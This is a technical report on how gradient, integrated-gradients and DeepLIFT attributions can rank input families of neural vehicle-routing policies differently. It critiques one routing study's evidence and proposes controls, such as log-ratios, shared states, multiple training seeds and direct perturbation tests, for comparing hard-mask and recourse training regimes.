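A third version estimated the shadow prices with a different algorithm, subgradient ascent, and agreed with the reference answer in 0% of cases on all three problems. Afifi says the algorithm broke down and keeps the result as a negative control. The result still shows that the success of the weighting depends heavily on the method used to compute the prices.

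### What a constant guess would score

The reference answer hardly varies at the level of whole problems. Afifi tried all 54 combinations of three training seeds, three measures of the size of a change, two normalisations and the three problems. The top family was always geometry for routing, prizes for orienteering and machine eligibility for scheduling.

Afifi presents this as evidence of robustness. Both versions named eligibility for all 59 scheduling decisions and were right each time, so eligibility was always the reference answer. A method that ignored the policy and always named eligibility would also score 100%, so these cases cannot distinguish a good method from a constant guess.

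Afifi does not publish the breakdown for the other two problems. The weighted version's 96.5% on the routing decisions would be impressive if geometry was the reference answer only half the time, but it would barely improve on always guessing geometry if geometry was the answer 95% of the time.

The third version, which scored 0%, gave the most weight to capacity in routing and to the travel budget in orienteering. If it also named those families for every decision, they were never the reference answer. That would leave two candidates on each problem, and always guessing the more common one would score at least 50%. The unweighted version's 35% on orienteering would then be worse than a constant guess.

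Afifi averages the shadow prices within a family instead of adding them, and on orienteering the two rules never give the same top family. There is a good independent reason to average, because geometry has far more constraints than prizes and a sum would favor geometry for that. But Afifi also justifies averaging by noting that it recovers the reference answer on orienteering, which makes the 77% on that problem a less independent result.

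### A reference answer for small changes

The search measures local sensitivity by finding which family needs the smallest change to alter the choice, which is close to what the plain gradient measures. Suppose the margin is 0.4 and its slopes are 4 for an order, 2 for the time on the road and 0.5 for a closing time. If the slopes stay constant, changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 would each bring the margin to zero. The input with the steepest slope needs the smallest change, so an exact search would agree with the gradient by construction. If the order were written in percent, its required change would be 10 instead of 0.1, the largest of the three.

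Afifi's random search only approximates this, and the 54 configurations did not vary the units of the inputs. A method that measures contributions relative to a baseline could measure them correctly and still score badly against such a reference.

The May paper did not test the plain gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, so its results do not show which of the July study's rankings is right. The May paper's reference answer for routing is geometry, and none of the three methods ranked that family first on the July study's attention policies. This mismatch is not evidence against the three methods, because the two studies used different policies and different mixes of constraints, and the May paper's families did not include the running state.

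### Randomising the weights

Weight randomisation does not require a known correct ranking. In its usual form, it compares the attribution scores themselves before and after randomising the network's weights. Scores that barely change cannot reflect what the network learned.

Sarpong and Commey describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient. A method that mistakenly assigned every time-window score to demand would still pass, because its scores would differ between a trained and a random network.

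*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the check on image classifiers. On the network VGG-16, the rank correlation between the trained and randomised scores was 0.01 for the gradient, 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.22 for DeepLIFT. The gradient passed most clearly because its correlation was the lowest. However, the paper also found that the gradient placed less of its attribution on the object in the picture than the other two methods did, and it warns that sensitivity to the weights does not imply faithfulness.

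The correlations are probably higher partly because integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by the input's distance from the baseline, which does not change when the weights do. The same factor could affect family rankings. In the RL4CO units, closing times are much farther from a zero baseline than orders are, so integrated gradients might rank time windows higher even on a random policy.

The routing study's randomisation check does not test this, because it compares how often deleting a customer changes the decision. A version for families would compute the family shares for both the trained and the random policy. If integrated gradients gave time windows over 40% for both policies, that share would be little evidence of what the trained policy had learned. If it gave them 20% for the random policy, training would be responsible for much of the lead. Even then, the check would show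 only that the ranking reflects training, not that it is correct.

### Questions that the scores cannot answer

Scores from certain attribution methods can't reliably answer some questions about a policy, however carefully someone computes them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) treat the use of attributions as a hypothesis test in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. A user uses the scores to decide whether a statement about the model is true, for instance that a higher income would lower the predicted probability of a loan default.

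Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP (a family of methods based on the Shapley value). It also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet. Any such method "can provably fail to improve on random guessing for inferring model behaviour". Random guessing means answering "yes" equally often whether a statement about the model's behaviour is true or false.

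A case with one input shows why completeness can hide the answer. Let $w$ be the time until a customer's window closes, with an actual value of 3 hours and a baseline of 0, and compare two possible models:

$$f_1(w) = 0.5\,w, \qquad f_2(w) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w) - 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w - 2).$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1.5 at 3 hours. With a single input, completeness forces the score to equal 1.5 for both. But if the window closes an hour later, $f_1$ rises to 2.0 and $f_2$ falls to 1.0, so nobody could tell from the score whether a later closing time would make the customer more or less attractive. The gradient distinguishes the models here, since it is 0.5 for $f_1$ and −0.5 for $f_2$. The theorem does not cover the gradient, which does not satisfy completeness, but the gradient could also give the wrong direction if the function turned just beyond 3 hours.

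The theorem shows only that these methods can fail on some networks. It does not rule them out for linear models, where the slope is the same everywhere, or for conclusions about infinitesimal changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a simple brute-force approach, querying the model repeatedly, can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients. The user must first choose a concrete task, such as finding out whether an extra hour on B's window would send the van to B. Running the policy with several later closing times then answers the question directly.

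The theorem concerns what a user can infer from one method's scores. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as showing that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable, because two methods could agree perfectly and both still leave the user guessing.

### Different criteria, different winners

No single test is decisive, so researchers often score methods on several criteria. *Playing the Network Backward* includes all three methods in such a comparison on 565 photographs. The table shows their scores on four of the criteria for two image classifiers, with the best of the three in bold.

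| Criterion | Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on the object (higher is better) | VGG-16 | 0.522 | **0.550** | 0.542 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.481 | 0.510 | **0.543** |
| Average output while removing top pixels (lower is better) | VGG-16 | 10.96 | 11.89 | **9.32** |
| | ResNet-50 | 5.91 | 5.83 | **5.29** |
| Largest change in scores under input noise (lower is better) | VGG-16 | 1.212 | **1.132** | 1.193 |
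| | ResNet-50 | 1.448 | **1.203** | 1.273 |
| Rank correlation with scores after randomisation (closer to zero is better) | VGG-16 | **0.013** | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| | ResNet-50 | **0.148** | 0.277 | 0.224 |

Each method does best on at least one criterion. The order of the methods can also depend on the network. Integrated gradients is worse than the gradient at finding the pixels that matter on VGG-16, but slightly better on ResNet-50.

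Some criteria are more relevant than others to a family ranking. The share of attribution on the object measures agreement with human outlines, but a network may well rely on the background. Stability under noise is desirable, but a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable. Removing pixels comes closest to testing what the network uses, and DeepLIFT does best on this test for both networks, by more than the statistical uncertainty. However, the test replaces pixels with the image's average colour, while integrated gradients measured contributions relative to a black image, and this mismatch could explain part of the deficit for integrated gradients.

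Sarpong and Commey report earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that came first on one measure often came last on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where these conflict. For a dispatcher, this would at least expose a ranking that fails on every measure, but it doesn't settle how much weight each measure should get.

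DeepLIFT's good results on images may not carry over to routing policies, many of which use attention layers. The comparison includes a vision transformer, a classifier built from similar layers, but it tests DeepLIFT only on the two convolutional networks.

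## When the methods can still agree on a regime effect

Gradient, integrated-gradients and DeepLIFT attributions can rank the input families differently and still agree on how a family's importance differs between two policies. This happens when each method overweights or underweights a family by the same factor for both policies, because the factor cancels when the policies are compared.

### A factor that cancels

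Let $s_{m,k,g}$ be the score that method $m$ gives to family $k$ under regime $g$, and suppose it is a product of two numbers:

$$s_{m,k,g} = c_{m,k} \times b_{k,g}.$$

The strength $b_{k,g}$ describes how strongly the policy responds to the family, whichever method measures it. The factor $c_{m,k}$ contains everything the method adds, such as units, distances from the baseline and rules for products. Dividing the score under recourse by the score under hard masks gives

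$$\frac{s_{m,k,\text{rec}}}{s_{m,k,\text{hard}}} = \frac{b_{k,\text{rec}}}{b_{k,\text{hard}}}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the method, so all methods give the same ratio. Their family rankings depend on $c_{m,k}$, so they can still differ.

Suppose recourse training multiplies the last term of the earlier artificial formula, $u = 4d + 0.5w + r \times r$, by 1.4. At $d = 0.2$, $w = 3$ and $r = 1$, the running state's score then rises from 2.0 to 2.8 with both the gradient and DeepLIFT (using the ordinary derivative for the product), and from 1.0 to 1.4 with integrated gradients.

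| Method | Running state's share before | After | Change | Ranked first before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 30.8% | 38.4% | +7.6 points | Demand |
| Integrated gradients | 30.3% | 37.8% | +7.5 points | Time window |
| DeepLIFT | 46.5% | 54.9% | +8.4 points | Running state |

The methods agree on the regime effect to within a point, although each still ranks a different input first.

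The product form holds exactly if the output is a sum of one function per family, the two regimes differ only in a constant that multiplies each function, and the user explains both policies on the same inputs with the same baseline. Under these conditions, multiplying a term by 1.4 also multiplies its derivative, average derivative and DeepLIFT multiplier by 1.4.

### Why log-ratios are safer than shares

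In the example, demand's gradient share falls from 61.5% to 54.8%, although its coefficient is still 4. Shares must add up to 100%, so if one rises, another has to fall. An auditor could wrongly conclude that recourse training made the policy less responsive to demand.

Shares can even move in opposite directions under two methods when the product form holds exactly. Suppose recourse training multiplies the response to the running state by 1.5 and the response to time windows by 3, and leaves demand alone. Two invented methods, P and Q, might give these scores:

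| Family | P, hard mask | P, recourse | Q, hard mask | Q, recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running state | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Time windows | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Demand | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Running state's share | 31% | 37% | 31% | 19% |

Both methods measure the same increase in the running state's score. The running state's share falls under Q because Q gives more weight to time windows, whose scores grew faster.

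Comparing two families directly avoids this. The change in the logarithm of their ratio is

$$\ln\frac{s_{m,k,\text{rec}}}{s_{m,j,\text{rec}}} - \ln\frac{s_{m,k,\text{hard}}}{s_{m,j,\text{hard}}} = \ln\frac{b_{k,\text{rec}}}{b_{k,\text{hard}}} - \ln\frac{b_{j,\text{rec}}}{b_{j,\text{hard}}},$$

and both the method's factors and the total over all families have disappeared. For P and Q alike, the running state gains 0.41 relative to demand and loses 0.69 relative to time windows. Log-ratios need no new data, since the ratio of two shares equals the ratio of the two scores.

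A family with almost no attribution can produce a large but meaningless log-ratio, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% counts as much as a rise from 20% to 60%.

### When the states or the function change

The artificial formula also shows how the argument fails. Suppose recourse training multiplies the $r \times r$ term by 1.6, but the van has been on the road for 0.7 hours instead of 1.

| Method | Running state's score | Share before | Share after |
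|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.00 → 2.24 | 30.8% | 33.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 → 0.78 | 30.3% | 25.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 2.00 → 1.57 | 46.5% | 40.5% |

The gradient is proportional to $r$, so its score changes by a factor of 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12. The other two scores are proportional to $r^2$ and change by a factor of 1.6 × 0.49 = 0.78. With a multiplier of 1.6, the methods disagree on the direction of the change whenever $r$ ends up between 0.63 and 0.79. A majority vote wouldn't help an auditor who wants to know how the policy itself changed, because two of the three methods show a decline even though the new formula responds more strongly to the running state at every value of $r$.

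The methods agree again when both formulas use the same $r$. At $r = 0.7$, the running state's share rises from 23.7% to 33.2% with the gradient, from 17.6% to 25.4% with integrated gradients, and from 29.9% to 40.5% with DeepLIFT.

Policies trained under different regimes visit different states. Each policy builds routes from its own choices, so two vans that start with the same instance soon differ in load and current time. A recourse policy can also reach states that a hard mask would have prevented, such as an overloaded van or a late arrival.

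Even when evaluated on the same states, the methods can disagree about a regime effect if training changes the form of the function. Suppose a policy's response to spare time changes from $1 - e^{-5x}$ to $1 - e^{-10x}$, so that it saturates sooner. At $x = 1$, the gradient falls from 0.034 to 0.0005, while the integrated-gradients score with a zero baseline rises slightly, from 0.993 to almost 1, so the two scores do not change by the same factor.

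### What the routing study's agreement amounts to

In Afifi's study, all three methods gave a larger share to "other", which includes the running state, under recourse. DeepLIFT's gain was about 20 points, two to three times as large as the others'. Agreement on direction alone is weak evidence, since three independent coin tosses all match a quarter of the time.

The difference in size may be less serious than it looks. If only one family's strength changes, the product form implies that the family's odds (its share divided by the share of everything else) change by the same factor under every method. A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 40% to 60% both multiply the odds by 2.25, so gains of 10 and 20 points can reflect the same change in the policy. If the share under the gradient instead rose from 30% to 40%, its odds would be multiplied by only 1.56, and the methods would disagree about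 the size of the change. Telling these cases apart requires the starting shares, but Afifi's text gives only the gains.

Afifi also didn't test the conditions for the product form. He doesn't mention evaluating both regimes on the same partial routes, and a network with attention layers is not a sum of one function per family. The factor argument therefore shows only that the agreement could reflect a real change in the policies.

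### Extra inputs that would mislead every method

Afifi states that the two decoders differ only in how they ensure feasibility, but mentions remaining capacity, time slack and recourse cost as inputs only for the recourse decoder. If the hard-mask decoder lacks some of these inputs, the share of "other" could rise without any change in how the policy decides.

Suppose a logit depends on the time to spare, $w - t$, where $w$ is a customer's closing time and $t$ is the current time. A hard-mask decoder that receives $t$ has to combine it with $w$. With $w = 3$, $t = 1$ and a zero baseline, the gradient assigns 50% to the running state, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT assign 25%. A recourse decoder that receives the difference as an input can use that input alone. If it does, all three methods assign 100% to the running state. All three therefore show a large regime effect, even though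 the logit is the same in both cases.

Other routing networks suggest that the gap between the two decoders may be smaller than Afifi's description implies. *MTL-KD* (2025) uses a hard mask and also gives its decoder the current load, the time, the remaining route duration and a flag for open routes. *Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (2026) also uses a hard mask and gives its decoder similar inputs, including separate remaining capacities for deliveries and return shipments and the length of the current route. According to *LMask* (2025), the decoders of Kwon and colleagues (2020) and Berto and colleagues (2024) also combine the current customer's vector with such running quantities.

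Afifi's hard-mask decoder probably also receives at least the load and the time. If so, the extra inputs would be the slack and the recourse cost. The July study doesn't link to any code that would confirm this.

### A mask that hides the state's influence

Even with identical inputs, a hard mask would bias the comparison, because the attributions credit the load for its effects on the logits but not for its effects through the mask.

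Suppose a hard-mask policy gives A a logit of 2.0, B 1.0 and C 2.5, whatever the load. A recourse policy starts with the same logits but subtracts 3 from C's logit for each crate the load falls short of C's order of five. Both policies choose A with three or four crates on board and C with five or more, so their decisions depend on the load in the same way.

With four crates on board, the gradient of A's log-probability with respect to the load is 0 for the hard-mask policy and −0.17 for the recourse policy. Integrated gradients with a baseline of six crates gives 0 and 0.73. DeepLIFT's score would also rise from zero, by an amount that depends on the software's rules. All three methods would show the recourse policy relying more on the running state, which is true of its logits but not of its decisions.

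The mask can also hide the load's influence on the customers that remain feasible. Yu and colleagues describe decoders that also mask infeasible customers inside the attention step. In these decoders, more customers drop out of the calculation as the load falls, which can change A's logit. The load causes this change through a yes-or-no mask, so it gets no attribution for it either.

Some solvers mix the regimes. Bi and colleagues mask only visited customers on most problems, but on the basic capacity problem they also mask customers whose orders don't fit. A mixed regime could help test the hidden-mask explanation. If making only the time windows soft raised the clock's share of the attribution and left the load's share unchanged, that would suggest credit moves into the logits whenever a constraint is removed from the mask.

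Afifi's search for small changes shows that recourse training affected the policies, because only the recourse policies had infeasible alternatives that a small change could make feasible. This is consistent with reliance moving into the logits, but it doesn't show that the decisions depend more on the running state overall.

### Agreement among related methods

*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, says that agreement between methods makes it less likely that an explanation is an artefact of one technique, but doesn't prove that the learned relationship is correct or causal. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarisation, reports the more cautious view that agreement among several methods may not be enough to establish their validity.

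How much agreement is worth depends on how closely the methods are related. *XALIGN* compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, and the first two are different ways of computing Shapley values. The routing study's three methods all pass derivatives or similar ratios backwards through the same network, and the study sorts their scores into the same families. If three estimates are equally noisy and their errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

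$$\frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.8, the three methods would be worth 1.15 independent ones. An artefact such as an extra input is worse than correlated noise, because it biases every method in the same direction and no amount of averaging removes it.

### Differences that come from retraining

Any comparison of regimes also compares separately trained networks, and attributions can change when a network is retrained under the same conditions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a collection of news articles. All the networks for a dataset were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The networks within five percentage points of the best accuracy gave almost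 indistinguishable outputs, but their attributions often varied widely.

Müller and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether the factor $c_{m,k}$ stays the same from one network to the next. For each network, they ranked ten pairs of methods from most to least agreeing. If methods differed by stable factors, the rankings should be similar for all the networks. When they measured agreement by the overlap of the top features, the average rank correlation between networks was 0.63 to 0.67, depending on the dataset. That is fairly stable, but they averaged only the statistically significant correlations, which probably inflates the figure. On a dataset of dry beans, the gradient and integrated gradients typically disagreed more than any other pair, yet on some networks they were among the pairs that agreed best.

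*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same predictions. The main experiment compared every pair of models from a set of four tree-based models and logistic regression across 24 datasets, giving 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of them, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. For example, on the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants, SHAP attributed a high-risk prediction mainly to prior convictions for a tree-based model, but mainly to age for logistic regression.

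A smaller comparison included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the class of model determines the explanation. The results for linear and tree-based models fit that conclusion, but two neural networks agreed only slightly more with each other than with models of another class. The neural-network result is the relevant one for routing policies, because both regimes use neural networks. It suggests that retraining alone could produce substantial differences in attribution, though the experiment used SHAP on tabular data, not the routing study's methods.

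The study also found an effect that has the same direction under two methods but a different size. Tree-based models agreed more with each other than with logistic regression, and the gap in average correlation was 0.261 under SHAP but only 0.078 under LIME. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of local linear approximations, which make different models look more alike. The LIME test covered only five datasets, which could also matter. The way a method works can therefore change the size of a gap by a factor of three, and it might have affected the gains in "other" too.

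### Controls for a regime comparison

The most direct remedy for unequal inputs is to give both policies the same inputs and retrain them, though this isn't perfect. Under a hard mask the recourse cost is always zero, so training never adjusts the weights attached to it, and they stay at their random initial values unless something such as weight decay shrinks them. The gradient could then give a sizeable score to an input that has never varied, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give it a score of zero.

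A researcher can compare the policies on common states by saving partial routes from both, so that neither is favoured, and having each policy choose the next stop from each saved route. Recourse routes that already violate a constraint need separate treatment, because a hard-mask policy has never encountered such states. On the common states, the researcher can calculate the log-ratio between two families for each decision and then average the log-ratios. Averaging the raw scores first would give more weight to decisions where a method's factors are large.

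Several training seeds are needed to distinguish the effect of the regime from random variation between training runs, and each trained policy should count as one observation, however many decisions it makes. Suppose four hard-mask policies give "other" shares of 20%, 24%, 19% and 25%, and four recourse policies give 29%, 35%, 27% and 33%. The average difference is 9 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points. With so few policies, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. Afifi trained enough seeds to calculate such intervals but reports none for the family shares.

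Policies with random weights can show how much of the effect comes from the set-up. If "other" gains 6 points between two untrained networks because one has more inputs, training can't have caused those 6 points. The routing study randomised its policies' weights, but only to compare the effects of deleting customers.

None of these controls deals with the mask. For that, the researcher has to change the running state directly and rerun the decision. The changes should make sense in the middle of a route, for example by increasing the van's capacity by one crate, which also adds one to the load, or moving the clock forward ten minutes as if the van had been stuck in traffic. Running the hard-mask policy once with the mask recomputed and once with the original mask separates the two paths. The results might look like these invented ones:

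| Policy | Decisions changed, mask recomputed | Decisions changed, original mask |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | 30% | 8% |
| Recourse | 31% | 31% |

The recourse figures are equal because that mask removes only visited customers, regardless of load or time. With these numbers, the decisions would depend on the running state about equally in both regimes, but the logits would depend on it far more under recourse. Attribution methods measure something closer to the right-hand column. If the left-hand column also rose sharply under recourse, that would be good evidence that the policy really does rely more on the running state there.

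This test needs no retraining and only a few extra passes through each network. It would be worth running first because it lets the auditor answer their question about decisions without relying on any attribution method.

### Regions where explanations agree

Other research looks for parts of the input space where different explanations of the same model agree. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) studies three methods that treat interactions between inputs differently. Partial dependence counts only an input's own effect, SHAP divides each interaction evenly among the inputs involved, and permutation importance credits each of those inputs with the whole interaction. The paper proves that the three methods agree when the model has no interactions.

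One of their examples is a model that outputs $x_0$ if $x_1$ is at least zero and $x_2$ otherwise, with all inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. On its own, $x_1$ has no average effect, so partial dependence gives it an importance of 0. Permutation importance gives it 1/6, because $x_1$ determines which of the other two inputs the model outputs. If the data is split at $x_1 = 0$, the model is linear on each side, and both methods give $x_1$ an importance of 0. Their algorithm places the split at 0.02, close to the correct value of 0.

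*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends this to disagreements caused by dependence between inputs. The algorithm tries many splits and keeps those that most reduce the difference between two chosen explanations. For a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals, one level of splits left 26% of the disagreement from interactions, two levels left 10%, and three left 3%. For disagreement from dependent inputs, the figures were 37%, 15% and 11%. The approach works best when effects change abruptly. If they change gradually, it may need so many regions that the explanation becomes hard to read.

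*GRANITE* can't measure a regime effect by itself, because its regions are sets of inputs to one fixed model and a change of regime replaces the model. But a researcher could use it to choose regions in which to compare the two policies. The regions would have to be the same for both policies, since otherwise the researcher would be comparing different situations. One region might contain the decisions where every remaining order fits in the van, and another the decisions where some don't. Comparing the policies within each region would reduce the distortion that arises when they visit different states.

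Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that when inputs are grouped, for example into patches of pixels, disagreements between explanation methods come from interactions between groups. They name integrated gradients among the methods practitioners struggle to tell apart. For routing, this suggests putting the remaining load in the same family as the orders, because the two jointly determine whether an order fits, but the analysis could then no longer separate the running state from demand. None of this work would remove the plain gradient's dependence on units, which affects even a model with no interactions.

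### Keeping only unanimous statements

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) leaves the disagreement unresolved and limits what a user may conclude. It considers all models that fit the data about equally well and keeps a statement only if it holds for all of them. This produces a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of inputs unranked.

Their example uses five networks trained on data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles. $x_2$ was more important than $x_1$ in four of the networks, but less important in the fifth, which was the second most accurate. Averaging would put $x_2$ first. The partial order correctly leaves the two unranked relative to each other, but places both above $x_3$ because they were more important than $x_3$ in all five networks.

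They vary the model and keep the attribution method fixed, but the same rule can apply across methods. In the artificial formula, the gradient ranks demand above the running state and the running state above the time window. Integrated gradients reverses this order, so no pair of inputs has a unanimous ranking. All three methods do agree that the running state's share rises when its term grows by 1.4, so that statement passes. It fails in the example where $r$ also falls to 0.7.

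With several seeds, the rule becomes stricter. In the invented figures for four policies per regime, the lowest share for "other" under recourse is 27% and the highest under the hard mask is 25%, so the share is higher under recourse in all 16 pairs. With three methods, all 48 comparisons would have to show a change in the same direction. A result that passed would be hard to explain by one method or one training run.

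But unanimity doesn't protect against errors that every comparison shares. If the recourse decoder has extra inputs, all 48 comparisons could agree for that reason alone. A handful of seeds also can't represent every good policy. Laberge and colleagues can check the whole set of equally good models only for simpler types, such as additive models and random forests. For a neural routing policy, a researcher can only train more policies and see whether the statement still holds.
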